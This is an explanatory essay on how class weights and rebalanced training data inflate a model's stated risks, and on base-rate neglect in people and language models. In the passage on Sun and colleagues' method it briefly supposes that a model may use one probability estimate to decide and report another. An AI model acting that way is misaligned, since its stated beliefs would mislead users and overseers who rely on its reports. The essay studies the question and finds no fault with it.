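Many designers don't follow Elkan's advice to keep the costs of errors out of training. They give missed threats extra weight in the training loss, or train the model on data with a far higher proportion of threats than it will encounter in use. Either choice changes the probabilities the model learns by an amount that can be calculated with simple algebra.

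### Scoring a stated probability

A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty based on a stated probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if every other probability gives a higher one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) names two popular strictly proper rules, squared error and log loss. If q is the stated probability that a threat is real, the squared error is (1 − q)² when the threat is real and q² when it is not. The average squared error over many cases is the *Brier score*. The log loss is −ln q when the threat is real and −ln(1 − q) when it is not.

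If the true probability is p, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the one before it is zero only when q = p. The expected log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative of the expected log loss to zero gives q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p), where q is the stated risk and p is the true risk, so the stated odds must equal the true odds. On the warning system's 1,080 flagged cases, a stated risk of 9.3% gives a total log loss of 333, compared with 350 for 5% and 380 for 20%.

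Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. The absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, has an expected value of p + q(1 − 2p). Whenever p is below one half, this is lowest at q = 0, so a model trained on absolute error would do best to lower the stated risk to 0% for every flagged case. Counting wrong decisions at a fixed threshold is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all probabilities on the same side of the threshold alike. With a threshold of 50%, stating 1% scores as well as stating 9.3%.

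*Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that log loss, under the name *cross-entropy*, is a common training loss for neural networks. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, and such rules can also serve as rewards for language models. If a flexible model trains on enough representative cases with an unweighted log loss, its predicted probabilities should therefore end up close to the true ones.

### What a weight does to the learned odds

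Now suppose the designer multiplies the penalty by w whenever the threat is real. The expected log loss becomes

−wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its lowest point moves to

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p).

The learned odds are w times the true odds. Squared error gives the same result. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) contains a short proof for log loss and the observation that the weight adds ln w to every case's log odds. The ranking of cases and the AUC therefore stay the same.

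With a weight of 10, the 100 real threats among the flagged cases count as 1,000 against 980 harmless ones, so the model learns that a flagged case has a 1,000/1,980, or 50.5%, probability of being a threat. Designers often *balance* the classes, weighting threats so that the two classes count equally. The warning system has 49 harmless cases for each threat, so balancing the classes requires a weight of 49.

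| Training | Stated risk, flagged cases | Stated risk, other cases | Threats the model predicts in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | 9.3% | 1.1% | 200 |
| Weight of 10 | 50.5% | 10.2% | 1,454 |
| Balanced (weight of 49) | 83.3% | 35.7% | 4,086 |

The model in the bottom row is correct by the standard of its training loss, because its probabilities would be right if half of all cases were threats.

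Rebalancing the training data has the same effect as weighting the loss. *Oversampling* duplicates threats, and *undersampling* discards harmless cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that both act like a weight because they change how much each class counts without changing the distribution within each class. The sign's likelihood ratio is still 5 in the balanced data, but the prior odds of a threat rise from 2:98 to 1:1. The odds of a threat when the sign is present therefore become 5:1, a probability of 83%.

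Large weights do occur in practice. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a suicide model whose developers weighted people who had died by suicide at 124/125 and everyone else at 1/125, to make the two groups equally important. These weights imply that about one person in 125 had died by suicide. If the model fully learned the shift the weights produce, it would give someone at that average risk, 0.8%, a predicted risk of 50%.

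### Elkan's rebalancing theorem

Elkan's theorem about changing the mix of examples is the same operation, which he uses to get correct decisions from a learning method with a fixed threshold. Suppose the method raises the alarm at a probability of p₀, usually 0.5, while the user's costs call for a threshold of p*. The theorem says to multiply the number of harmless training cases by

[p*/(1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀)/p₀].

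When p₀ is 0.5, the second factor is 1. A cost ratio of 10 gives p* = 1/11, so the designer should keep a tenth of the harmless cases, chosen at random. The flagged group then has 100 threats and 98 harmless cases, and the model estimates a 50.5% risk for that group, the same as with a weight of 10. Its estimate for the other cases is 10.2%. With a 50% threshold, the alarm sounds only for the flagged cases, which is right for a cost ratio of 10.

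The theorem guarantees correct decisions at one threshold for one cost ratio, but not correct probabilities. The 50.5% would therefore mislead users with other cost ratios, as any inflated risk does.

Balancing the classes also sets a cost ratio, though the designer may not realize it. Because there are 49 harmless cases for each threat, a balanced model with a 50% threshold acts as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, regardless of how much harm a miss does. A case with a 5% true probability of being a threat gets a stated risk of 72% and sets off the alarm, although a user who considers a miss only 10 times as bad as a false alarm should not raise one.

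### Caution counted twice

The worst results come when designers put the costs into both the training and the threshold. Suppose one team, told that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, trains the model with a weight of 10. Another team receives the model, takes its outputs for probabilities and, knowing the same cost ratio, sets the threshold at 1/11. The alarm now sounds whenever ten times the true odds reach 1:10, which means true odds of 1:100. That is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 100. In general, a weight of w and a threshold of t together act on a cost ratio of

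w × (1 − t)/t.

In the warning system, the cases without the sign have a stated risk of 10.2%, above the 9.1% threshold, so the alarm sounds for all 10,000 cases. At the real cost ratio of 10, the 9,800 false alarms lose 9,800 units. That is almost five times the 2,000 units lost with the system switched off, even though both teams made sensible choices. Raising the alarm only for the flagged cases would lose 1,980 units.

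A team can just as easily make the opposite mistake by converting the outputs back to true probabilities but leaving the threshold at 50%. That threshold treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad (a cost ratio of 1). No case in the warning system reaches 50%, so the alarm never sounds.

### Experiments with rebalanced data

Most tests of these predictions come from medicine, where the outcome of interest is usually rare and developers often balance their training data. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regressions on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique). Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of an outcome. SMOTE creates new rare cases by picking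 points on the line between two real ones.

Their case study used 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumor, a fifth of whom had cancer. Balancing left the AUC at 0.79 to 0.80 but made the stated risks far too high. The researchers measured this with the *calibration intercept*, the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its stated risks right on average. A negative intercept means the risks are too high. They also ran 24 simulated scenarios 2,000 times each, with three levels of outcome rarity. The measured intercepts were close to the value expected from the odds shift, which is minus the logarithm of the number of harmless cases per real one.

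| Data | Share with the outcome | Intercept the odds shift predicts | Measured intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumors | 19% | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |
| Simulation | 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

At a threshold of 50%, the logistic regression trained on the original tumor data caught only 31% of cancers, while the balanced models caught about 70% to 75%. The original model did as well once the researchers lowered its threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. The balanced models could do harm if doctors treated their risk estimates as accurate. For a doctor who refers women for specialist surgery at a risk of 30% or more, using the balanced models was worse than referring nobody.

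Logistic regression is a simple method, and the result might not hold for others. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) therefore tested six learning algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, including random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. The researchers paired each algorithm with five treatments of the data and compared the 30 resulting models in 18 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 datasets for each. On average, no corrected model was better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. The corrected models consistently overestimated risk, except for the random forest with oversampling, which often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. But that combination also overestimated risk in a case study of deaths among 34,098 intensive care patients.

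Real datasets are a stronger test of a theory than simulated data, which may make it look better than it is. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) assembled ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the mix of cases changed. Across the datasets, the typical AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.01 depending on the method, while the typical Brier score (higher is worse) rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one model of undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the participants had, undersampling left the AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184.

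Their sepsis dataset shows that balancing inflates the predicted probability of the rarer outcome, whichever one the developer calls the event. The model predicted survival, and 92.6% of patients survived, so balancing made it understate survival and overstate the risk of death. These comparisons may also understate the effect of balancing. A model of cardiovascular death had a Brier score of 0.201 before any resampling, although giving every patient the base rate would score about 0.03. An ordinary logistic regression shouldn't be so far off, so the developers may already have balanced the classes through the loss.

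### Why tree ensembles respond differently

The odds shift describes the optimal prediction under a weighted loss, which a trained model may not reach. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, with between 1.9 and 70 common cases for each rare one. Liu measured *expected calibration error*, which groups cases into bands by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated and observed rates. The error was 0.052 on the original data. Class weights raised it only to 0.058, while SMOTE raised it to 0.061, oversampling to 0.064 and undersampling to 0.186.

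Weights probably had little effect in Liu's forests because each tree can keep splitting until every final group holds only one kind of case, and weighting can't change the proportions in a group that contains only threats. Duplicated cases would land in the same pure groups, which may also explain why oversampling did little harm to the random forests in Carriero and colleagues' simulations. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) describes a similar limit for weighted log loss, where class weights stop influencing a classifier once it separates the training data perfectly.

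Undersampling raised the error most on the dataset with the rarest outcome, from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small sample that undersampling left, about 50 training cases, because a random forest trained on another balanced sample of that size had a similar error of 0.397. But balancing had shifted the odds in that sample too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the shifted odds. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a 50% risk. With a true rate of 1.4%, its error would be 0.486, so the shifted odds alone could account for errors of this size.

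### How the inflation escaped notice

More than 34,000 works have cited SMOTE since it was introduced in 2002. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and related methods, none of which reported a calibration measure. The reviewers chose prominent papers rather than a random sample, but these are the papers most likely to have shaped practice.

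The most commonly reported measure, used in 41 of the studies, was the *G-mean*. It is calculated by multiplying the share of threats that set off the alarm by the share of harmless cases that don't, then taking the square root. When threats are rare and the threshold stays at 50%, a calibrated model catches few of them and has a low G-mean. Balancing the data raises the stated risks, so more threats cross the threshold and the G-mean rises, even if the model is no better at telling threats from harmless cases.

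Intharah and colleagues checked this in 636 comparisons, using six learning methods on each of 106 datasets. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of the comparisons by G-mean but in only 49.7% by AUC, and it worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636. For random forests and gradient boosting, choosing a better threshold without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE. Only three of the 71 studies had compared threshold adjustment with the other methods.

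Developers of models intended for patients also rarely recalibrate after correcting for imbalance. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had corrected for imbalance in 41 of 167 models of suicide and self-harm, and had recalibrated only one of the 41 afterwards. Developers had assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167.

### Can weighting help a model learn?

The best argument for weighting is that it may improve discrimination. A model with limited capacity can't match the true probability everywhere, and an unweighted loss may lead it to neglect the rare class. Elkan gives an example from decision trees, which developers often *prune* by removing splits that don't reduce the number of errors. When threats are rare, pruning can remove every split.

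In the warning system, a tree that splits on the sign gives the flagged cases a 9.3% risk and the others 1.1%. Both are below 50%, so the tree labels every case harmless with or without the split. Pruning therefore removes the split, and the model then gives every case a 2% risk, with an AUC of 0.50. A weight of 10 raises the flagged group's risk to 50.5%. The split now reduces the weighted errors from 2,000 to 1,980, so pruning keeps the split, which contains the only useful information in the data.

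But this happens because splits are judged by errors at a 50% threshold. Log loss would keep the split without any weight. Elkan himself suggests leaving the tree unpruned, or nearly so, and smoothing its probability estimates. Weighting has no general advantage in theory either. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, studied the average of the two shares that make up the G-mean. They proved that, under mild conditions, a balanced loss and a well-chosen threshold on good probability estimates both approach the best possible value as data accumulate. Any benefit from weighting must come from limited data or a limited model.

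Very large weights can also weaken a model's incentive to learn. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out that in the extreme case where the loss counts only one class, a model gains nothing by learning.

The evidence on whether oversampling improves discrimination varies by learning method. In a benchmark described in the review by Intharah and colleagues, Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. SMOTE raised the average AUC of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900. These are large gains, but the benchmark included no strong tree ensemble. In the reviewers' own tests, SMOTE made no reliable difference to the AUC of random forests or gradient boosting.

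In Carriero and colleagues' simulations where 2% of cases had the outcome, balancing the data slightly improved discrimination for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for gradient boosting. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Weighting can be worth trying with a weak learner, provided the developer checks the ranking on new cases and then corrects the probabilities.

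### Undoing the shift

If a model has learned the full shift, dividing its odds by the weight restores the true probability. A stated risk of 50.5% is odds of 1,000:980, and dividing by 10 gives 100:980, or 9.3%. The balanced model's 83% is odds of 5:1, and dividing by 49 also gives 9.3%. This *odds correction* requires only the weight or the two base rates, not new data. Elkan derives it for any difference in base rate between training and use.

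The correction understates the risk if the model learned less than the full shift in the odds. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) calls the difference between the intended and the learned shift *slippage*. Suppose that training with a weight of 10 only tripled the odds, so that the model puts the flagged cases at 23%. Dividing the odds by 10 then gives 3%, and a user with a threshold of 9.1% would not raise an alarm on cases that warrant one.

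Something like this may have happened in Liu's test of the odds correction on gradient boosting with SMOTE. The correction did not improve the calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096 and, on one dataset, rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu's explanation is that SMOTE's invented cases change what the rare class looks like as well as its share of the data. Slippage could also explain the result, because SMOTE had barely worsened the calibration of these models, and the formula may have corrected for a shift that had not occurred.

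*Recalibration* measures the shift on held-out cases with the natural mix instead of guessing it. The simplest version adds one constant to every case's log-odds. This was nearly always enough for van den Goorbergh and colleagues' logistic regressions, bringing the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, it fixed the average risk but not the spread, so some models still gave risks that were too extreme or too moderate. More flexible methods can correct the spread too. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the outcomes, and *isotonic regression* fits any curve that never decreases. In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling cut the average error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025.

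None of these methods can restore information that the model failed to learn. In Andersen and colleagues' data on cardiovascular death, undersampling cut the AUC from 0.73 to 0.65, and a recalibration curve that keeps cases in the same order can't raise it. Recalibration also uses cases that could have gone into training. With Platt scaling, Liu's SMOTE models had an average AUC of 0.848, down from 0.867 and no better than the 0.850 of models trained on the original data. Those models didn't receive the same recalibration, so the experiment doesn't show that SMOTE adds anything beyond what recalibrating an ordinary model would achieve.

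## Base-rate neglect in people, tests and models

Training on balanced data makes the warning system put the risk of flagged cases at 83% instead of the correct 9.3%, because half of the cases in that data are threats. People can arrive at the same figure through *base-rate neglect*, which is judging a case by how well the evidence fits a threat while ignoring how rare threats are. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, this means leaving out the prior odds, so the sign's likelihood ratio of 5 becomes odds of 5:1, or 83%. A cruder version of the mistake is to take the risk to be 50%, the share of real threats that show the sign.

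### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

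The odds that the man is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the second group as in the first (70/30 divided by 30/70), whatever the description's likelihood ratio. If a description justifies an answer of 50% in the first group, it justifies 84% in the second. The groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

The participants used the base rate when they knew nothing about the man, answering 30% and 70% in the two groups. But when they read a description of "Dick", which the researchers wrote to contain no clue to his profession, they disregarded the base rate, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

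Kahneman and Tversky argued that people neglect base rates because they judge probability by *representativeness*, meaning how closely a case resembles a typical member of a category. They gave psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable man with a taste for science fiction, and asked which of nine subjects he was likely to be studying. The students' rankings correlated at 0.97 with other people's rankings of how similar he was to students of each subject, and at −0.65 with estimates of how many students each subject had. Over 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the estimates gave humanities and education about three times as many students. The psychology students also had little faith in the kind of personality test behind the sketch.

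People also neglect base rates when there is no stereotype to match, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. The cab in a hit-and-run is identified as Green by a witness who gets each color right 80% of the time in tests. The prior odds of a Green cab are 15:85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 60:85, a probability of 41%. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) found that the median answer was 80% and that only about 10% of people came near 41%.

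Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems, and combine only pieces that seem equally relevant. In an earlier experiment she describes, half the participants chose the argument that only the witness mattered, though the correct argument was among the options. The journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), reports that people do combine base rates with other evidence when both seem equally relevant, for example because the base rate suggests a cause.

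Expertise does not prevent base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports varying degrees of it in many surgeons' answers to written cases. In one case, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan that detects 85% of fractures and wrongly flags 25% of healthy wrists. A positive scan raises the chance to only about 15%.

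### Are people irrational?

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the difficulty comes from how researchers present the numbers. People did better with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. The warning system's table uses such counts. 100 of the 1,080 flagged cases are real, so readers have no separate base rate to forget. Graphics may also help. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* cites a study in which 8% of clinicians' estimates were successful when they received a test's error rates as percentages, and 73% when they received a graphic.

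These results show that people can combine a base rate with other evidence, but not that they understand counts better than probabilities in general, because natural frequencies also require less arithmetic.

Participants may also have had reason to doubt that the base rate applied. If a researcher picks a description because it sounds like an engineer, the share of engineers in the pile is little evidence of that man's profession. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, therefore had participants draw the descriptions themselves, and their answers moved closer to Bayes' rule. The cab problem leaves similar room for doubt because it gives each company's share of the city's cabs but not its share of accidents. An answer of 80% would be right if Green cabs caused half of all accidents, though nothing in the problem suggests that they do.

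Experiments with balls avoid these doubts. A die or another visible random device selects one of two cages with known mixtures of balls, and participants see a sample before guessing which cage it came from. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalyzed several such experiments and found that Bayes' rule predicted people's choices better than any other single rule. People's expected rate of correct guesses was over 96% of the best achievable rate, though wrong choices barely lower this rate when the two cages are nearly equally likely. A significant share of participants still gave too much weight to the sample, and others gave too much to the prior.

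The dispute concerns how well people reason, and it doesn't make 83% the right risk for the flagged cases.

### Telling neglect from a high cost ratio

Suppose one operator of the warning system neglects the base rate and considers a miss as bad as a false alarm. She assigns a probability of 83% to the flagged cases and 36% to the others. Her threshold is 50%, so she raises the alarm on the 1,080 flagged cases. A second operator has the correct probabilities, 9.3% and 1.1%, but considers a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm. His threshold is 2%, so he raises the same alarms.

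Adding more signs of different strengths would not distinguish the two operators by their actions, even though only the first has a false belief. As with the balanced model, ignoring prior odds of 2:98 has the same effect on her actions as multiplying her cost ratio by 49.

The two operators can be told apart by asking each for a probability when no action is at stake and comparing the answer with the rate at which such cases are real. The first operator answers 83% and the second 9.3%. The question should leave out the consequences of errors, since mentioning them might shift the answer, and a proper scoring rule gives both operators a reason to answer honestly. If an operator can't give a probability, changing the base rate also distinguishes them. Where only one case in 1,000 is real, a case showing the sign has a 0.5% chance of being real, so the second operator stops raising the alarm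 while the first continues.

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They ask a model separately for a probability and for a decision under stated costs, then divide the decision's excess loss into two parts. *Belief loss* would remain even if the model took the best action for its stated probability. The *optimization residual* arises because the model took some other action.

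At a cost ratio of 1, raising the alarm on all the flagged cases loses 880 units more than holding. If a model raises the alarm, all 880 units are belief loss if it assigns the cases a probability of 83%, and optimization residual if it assigns them 9.3%. The residual is negative when the action is better than the stated probability implies, which may mean that the model uses one estimate to decide and reports another.

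### One detector at three base rates

A model can make the same error as the first operator even if its developers understood base rates. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that sorts customer messages with a model. One message in ten was a complaint when the bank tested the model, but four in ten are complaints after a service outage. This is *prevalence shift*, a change in how common each class is while the cases within each class look the same as before.

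A hypothetical detector catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. The table shows its results for 100,000 cases at three base rates.

| Base rate | Real threats flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 4,900 | 27.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

The detector classifies 95% of cases correctly in every row, and its ROC curve is the same in all three. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of threats and harmless cases will find that 95% of its alarms are real. If the model then assigns a 95% risk to every flagged case, it will be calibrated in the test but will overstate the risk more than threefold where 2% of cases are threats.

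Moving a model from a low base rate to a higher one makes it understate the risk. A detector built where 0.1% of cases are real will give flagged cases a risk of 1.9%. At a site where 2% of cases are real, the true risk is 27.9%. A user with a cost ratio of 10 should raise the alarm on all these flagged cases, but will not raise it on any of them if they trust the model's 1.9%.

Mass screening of people has the same problem as the cargo scanner. Bar-Hillel cites a 1975 warning by the psychologist David Lykken that even a highly accurate lie detector is likely to give wrong results if a company tests all its employees and few are guilty.

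Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the base-rate argument to software that looks for attackers in computer logs. In his example, a system produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. If the software catches all 20 but also flags 1% of the harmless records, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only 0.2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. The false-alarm rate therefore limits such a system far more than its ability to spot attacks does.

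Axelsson counts each record as a separate case. Software that groups related records and raises one alarm per suspected attack has fewer harmless cases to misclassify, so its base rate of attacks is higher.

### Correcting a probability to a new base rate

The odds correction that undoes rebalancing also works when a model moves to a new base rate, and Elkan proves a general formula for it. Write p for the original probability, b for the base rate at which it is correct, and b′ for the new base rate. The corrected probability is

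p′ = b′ × (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The formula is easier to follow in odds:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

The detector's 95% corresponds to odds of 19:1 when threats and harmless cases are equally common. The prior odds are then 1:1, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 19. At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 2:98, so the new odds are 38:98, which is a probability of 27.9%, as in the table.

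The proof assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, so that real threats and harmless cases each produce every kind of evidence at the same rate as before. Suppose instead that harmless cases at the new site look more suspicious and the detector flags 10% of them. It then raises 9,800 false alarms, and only 16% of its alarms are real, but the formula still gives 27.9%. The formula also needs a correct starting probability, so it can't repair a model that was already miscalibrated at the old base rate.

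If nobody knows the new base rate, one can estimate it from the share of cases that the detector flags. At a base rate of 2%, a detector that flags 95% of threats and 5% of harmless cases flags 6.8% of all cases. Subtracting the 5% it would flag if there were no threats, then dividing by the 90-point difference between the two rates, gives 2%. When threats are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can badly distort this estimate. If the base rate is 0.1% and the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 5.5%, a calculation that still assumes 5% gives about 0.7%, more than six times the true base rate.

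Another method starts with a guessed base rate and corrects the model's probability for each case to that rate. It then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. Iqbal and colleagues tried this on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options without task-specific training. Jev has no training base rate to correct from, so they used its average prediction on a set of unlabeled examples.

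When the mix of classes varied, the method reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no reliable effect on three other datasets. Before the mix was changed, Jev's error was already about 10 points on financial sentiment and about 28 on hate speech, so correcting the base rate removed only a small part of its miscalibration. Recalibration with labeled examples reduced the error on both tasks much more.

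### Language models with a stated base rate

Early chat models often neglected base rates even when the question stated them. Mu and colleagues gave people and OpenAI's models the same cage problems. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, and its expected success was 12% below that of people in one experiment and 22% below in another. GPT-4 generally identified the need for Bayes' rule but made algebra mistakes, while GPT-4o did slightly better than people. Problems described in words may have been harder. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that language models gave more weight to vivid personality traits than to base rates, as Kahneman and Tversky's participants had.

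Current models have little trouble using base rates when the numbers are laid out clearly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on newly written scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. The models' direct answers were close to exact, which left almost no room for natural frequencies to improve them.

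Jhang then put the numbers into prose and tested four other models with reasoning turned off. Their answers were off by an average of 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.1 for gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned before answering. Jhang was also testing unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13, which may explain some of the error.

Working through the arithmetic helped most. In a later experiment with four models, the average error was 5.05 points for direct answers and 0.76 when the prompt asked for the calculation first. Asking for several candidate answers raised the error to 7.75, and asking for a weight on each candidate raised it to 10.51. Asking for the right quantities didn't reliably help. In the earlier prose problems, Jhang had tried a prompt that asked for the prior, then the shift due to the evidence, then the final estimate. It reduced one model's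 error from 24 points to 17 but made the other three non-reasoning models worse.

These errors do not all overstate the risk. Jhang reports how large they are but not whether the answers were too high or too low, and some may come from copying a number in the problem. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, 44% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched or nearly matched one of the problem's three percentages. For a rare threat, copying the detector's hit rate overstates the risk, while copying the base rate understates it.

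A user may also supply past cases and leave the model to work out the rates. Sun and colleagues tested this with lists of examples that had up to five features. With no features, the model only has to read the base rate off 50 past outcomes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models made no consequential errors with zero or one feature when they reasoned first. As the number of features grew, some models began to state wrong probabilities, perhaps partly because they assumed a different pattern in the data from the one the researchers had used.

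When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for accurate probabilities, the probabilities improved but the decisions did not always improve with them. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions but not the probabilities. A developer could therefore train a model to raise the right alarms while the risks it states are still wrong.

### When the base rate is left to the model

A doctor who describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis often leaves out the base rate, so the model has to supply one. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared a language model with 553 clinicians on five cases. In a case of possible pneumonia, the model's median estimate before any test was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. The reference range was 25% to 42%.

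After a positive test, both the model and the clinicians put the risk at 95%, although the correct range was 46% to 65%. The model's medians imply that a positive test multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 7, while the reference values imply about 2.6. The model therefore overstated both the initial risk and the strength of the evidence. After a negative test, these errors partly canceled out, and the model's estimate of 25% was much closer to the correct 10% to 19%. The model may have used a base rate that was too high rather than neglecting the base rate.

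A model's answers can also be consistent with its own base rate without showing that the model uses one. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, were told that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. Their final answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates.

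But in at least 99% of trials, the models also put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever performed it must be the doctor, whatever the base rate, so the task hardly tests whether the models use the base rate. The order of the questions also affected Claude's final answer, which was 100% in all 210 sessions that began with the question about who performs surgery and had a median of 95% in the others.

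Results from other experiments conflict on whether models give new evidence too much weight or too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) suggests that models choosing experiments largely overwrote their prior beliefs after the first results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), by contrast, reports that every pre-trained model tested changed its beliefs by less than Bayes' rule requires, although larger models were more consistent with the rule. A model that underreacts this way would assign too low a probability to a rare threat even when the evidence for it was strong, so its users would miss more threats.

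General warnings about bias do not seem to help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and two open models on judgment problems that included base rates, anchoring and sunk costs. Prompts meant to counter the biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%. This result covers all the judgment biases together and might differ for base rates alone. Jhang's tests give much better support for supplying the base rate and asking the model to do the calculation.

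## Decision rules that guard against the worst case

A developer can supply a base rate only if somebody has measured it. Otherwise the user may have only a range of probabilities, with the threshold somewhere inside it. Several decision rules for such cases guard against the worst case, and they can lead to different decisions on the same evidence.

Suppose the probability of a real threat, p, is somewhere between 2% and 30%. A miss means a loss of 5 units and a false alarm a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 1 − p from raising the alarm and 5p from not raising it, so raising the alarm has the lower expected loss when p is above one in six, or 16.7%.

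| Action | Loss if p = 2% | Loss if p = 30% | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Hold | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 |

At a probability of 16%, the midpoint of the range, the expected loss is 0.84 units from an alarm and 0.80 from holding, so someone who uses the midpoint would hold. But the evidence gives no reason to use the midpoint rather than any other value in the range.

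### Maxmin expected utility

Under *maxmin expected utility*, a decision-maker values each action at its lowest expected utility over a set C of probability distributions, and takes the action with the highest value:

maximize over actions a: min over P in C of E_P[u(a)].

Here u is utility, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. If utility is minus the loss, the rule is to pick the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the table, that loss is 0.98 for raising the alarm and 1.50 for holding, so a maxmin user raises the alarm.

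In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices fit this formula, for some utility function and some closed, convex set C, exactly when the choices meet five conditions. Three are standard: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option whose outcome is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high. The fourth, *uncertainty aversion*, is that someone who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The fifth, *certainty-independence*, is that mixing each of two gambles with the same fixed outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which one the person prefers. Classical theory requires this for mixtures with any third gamble.

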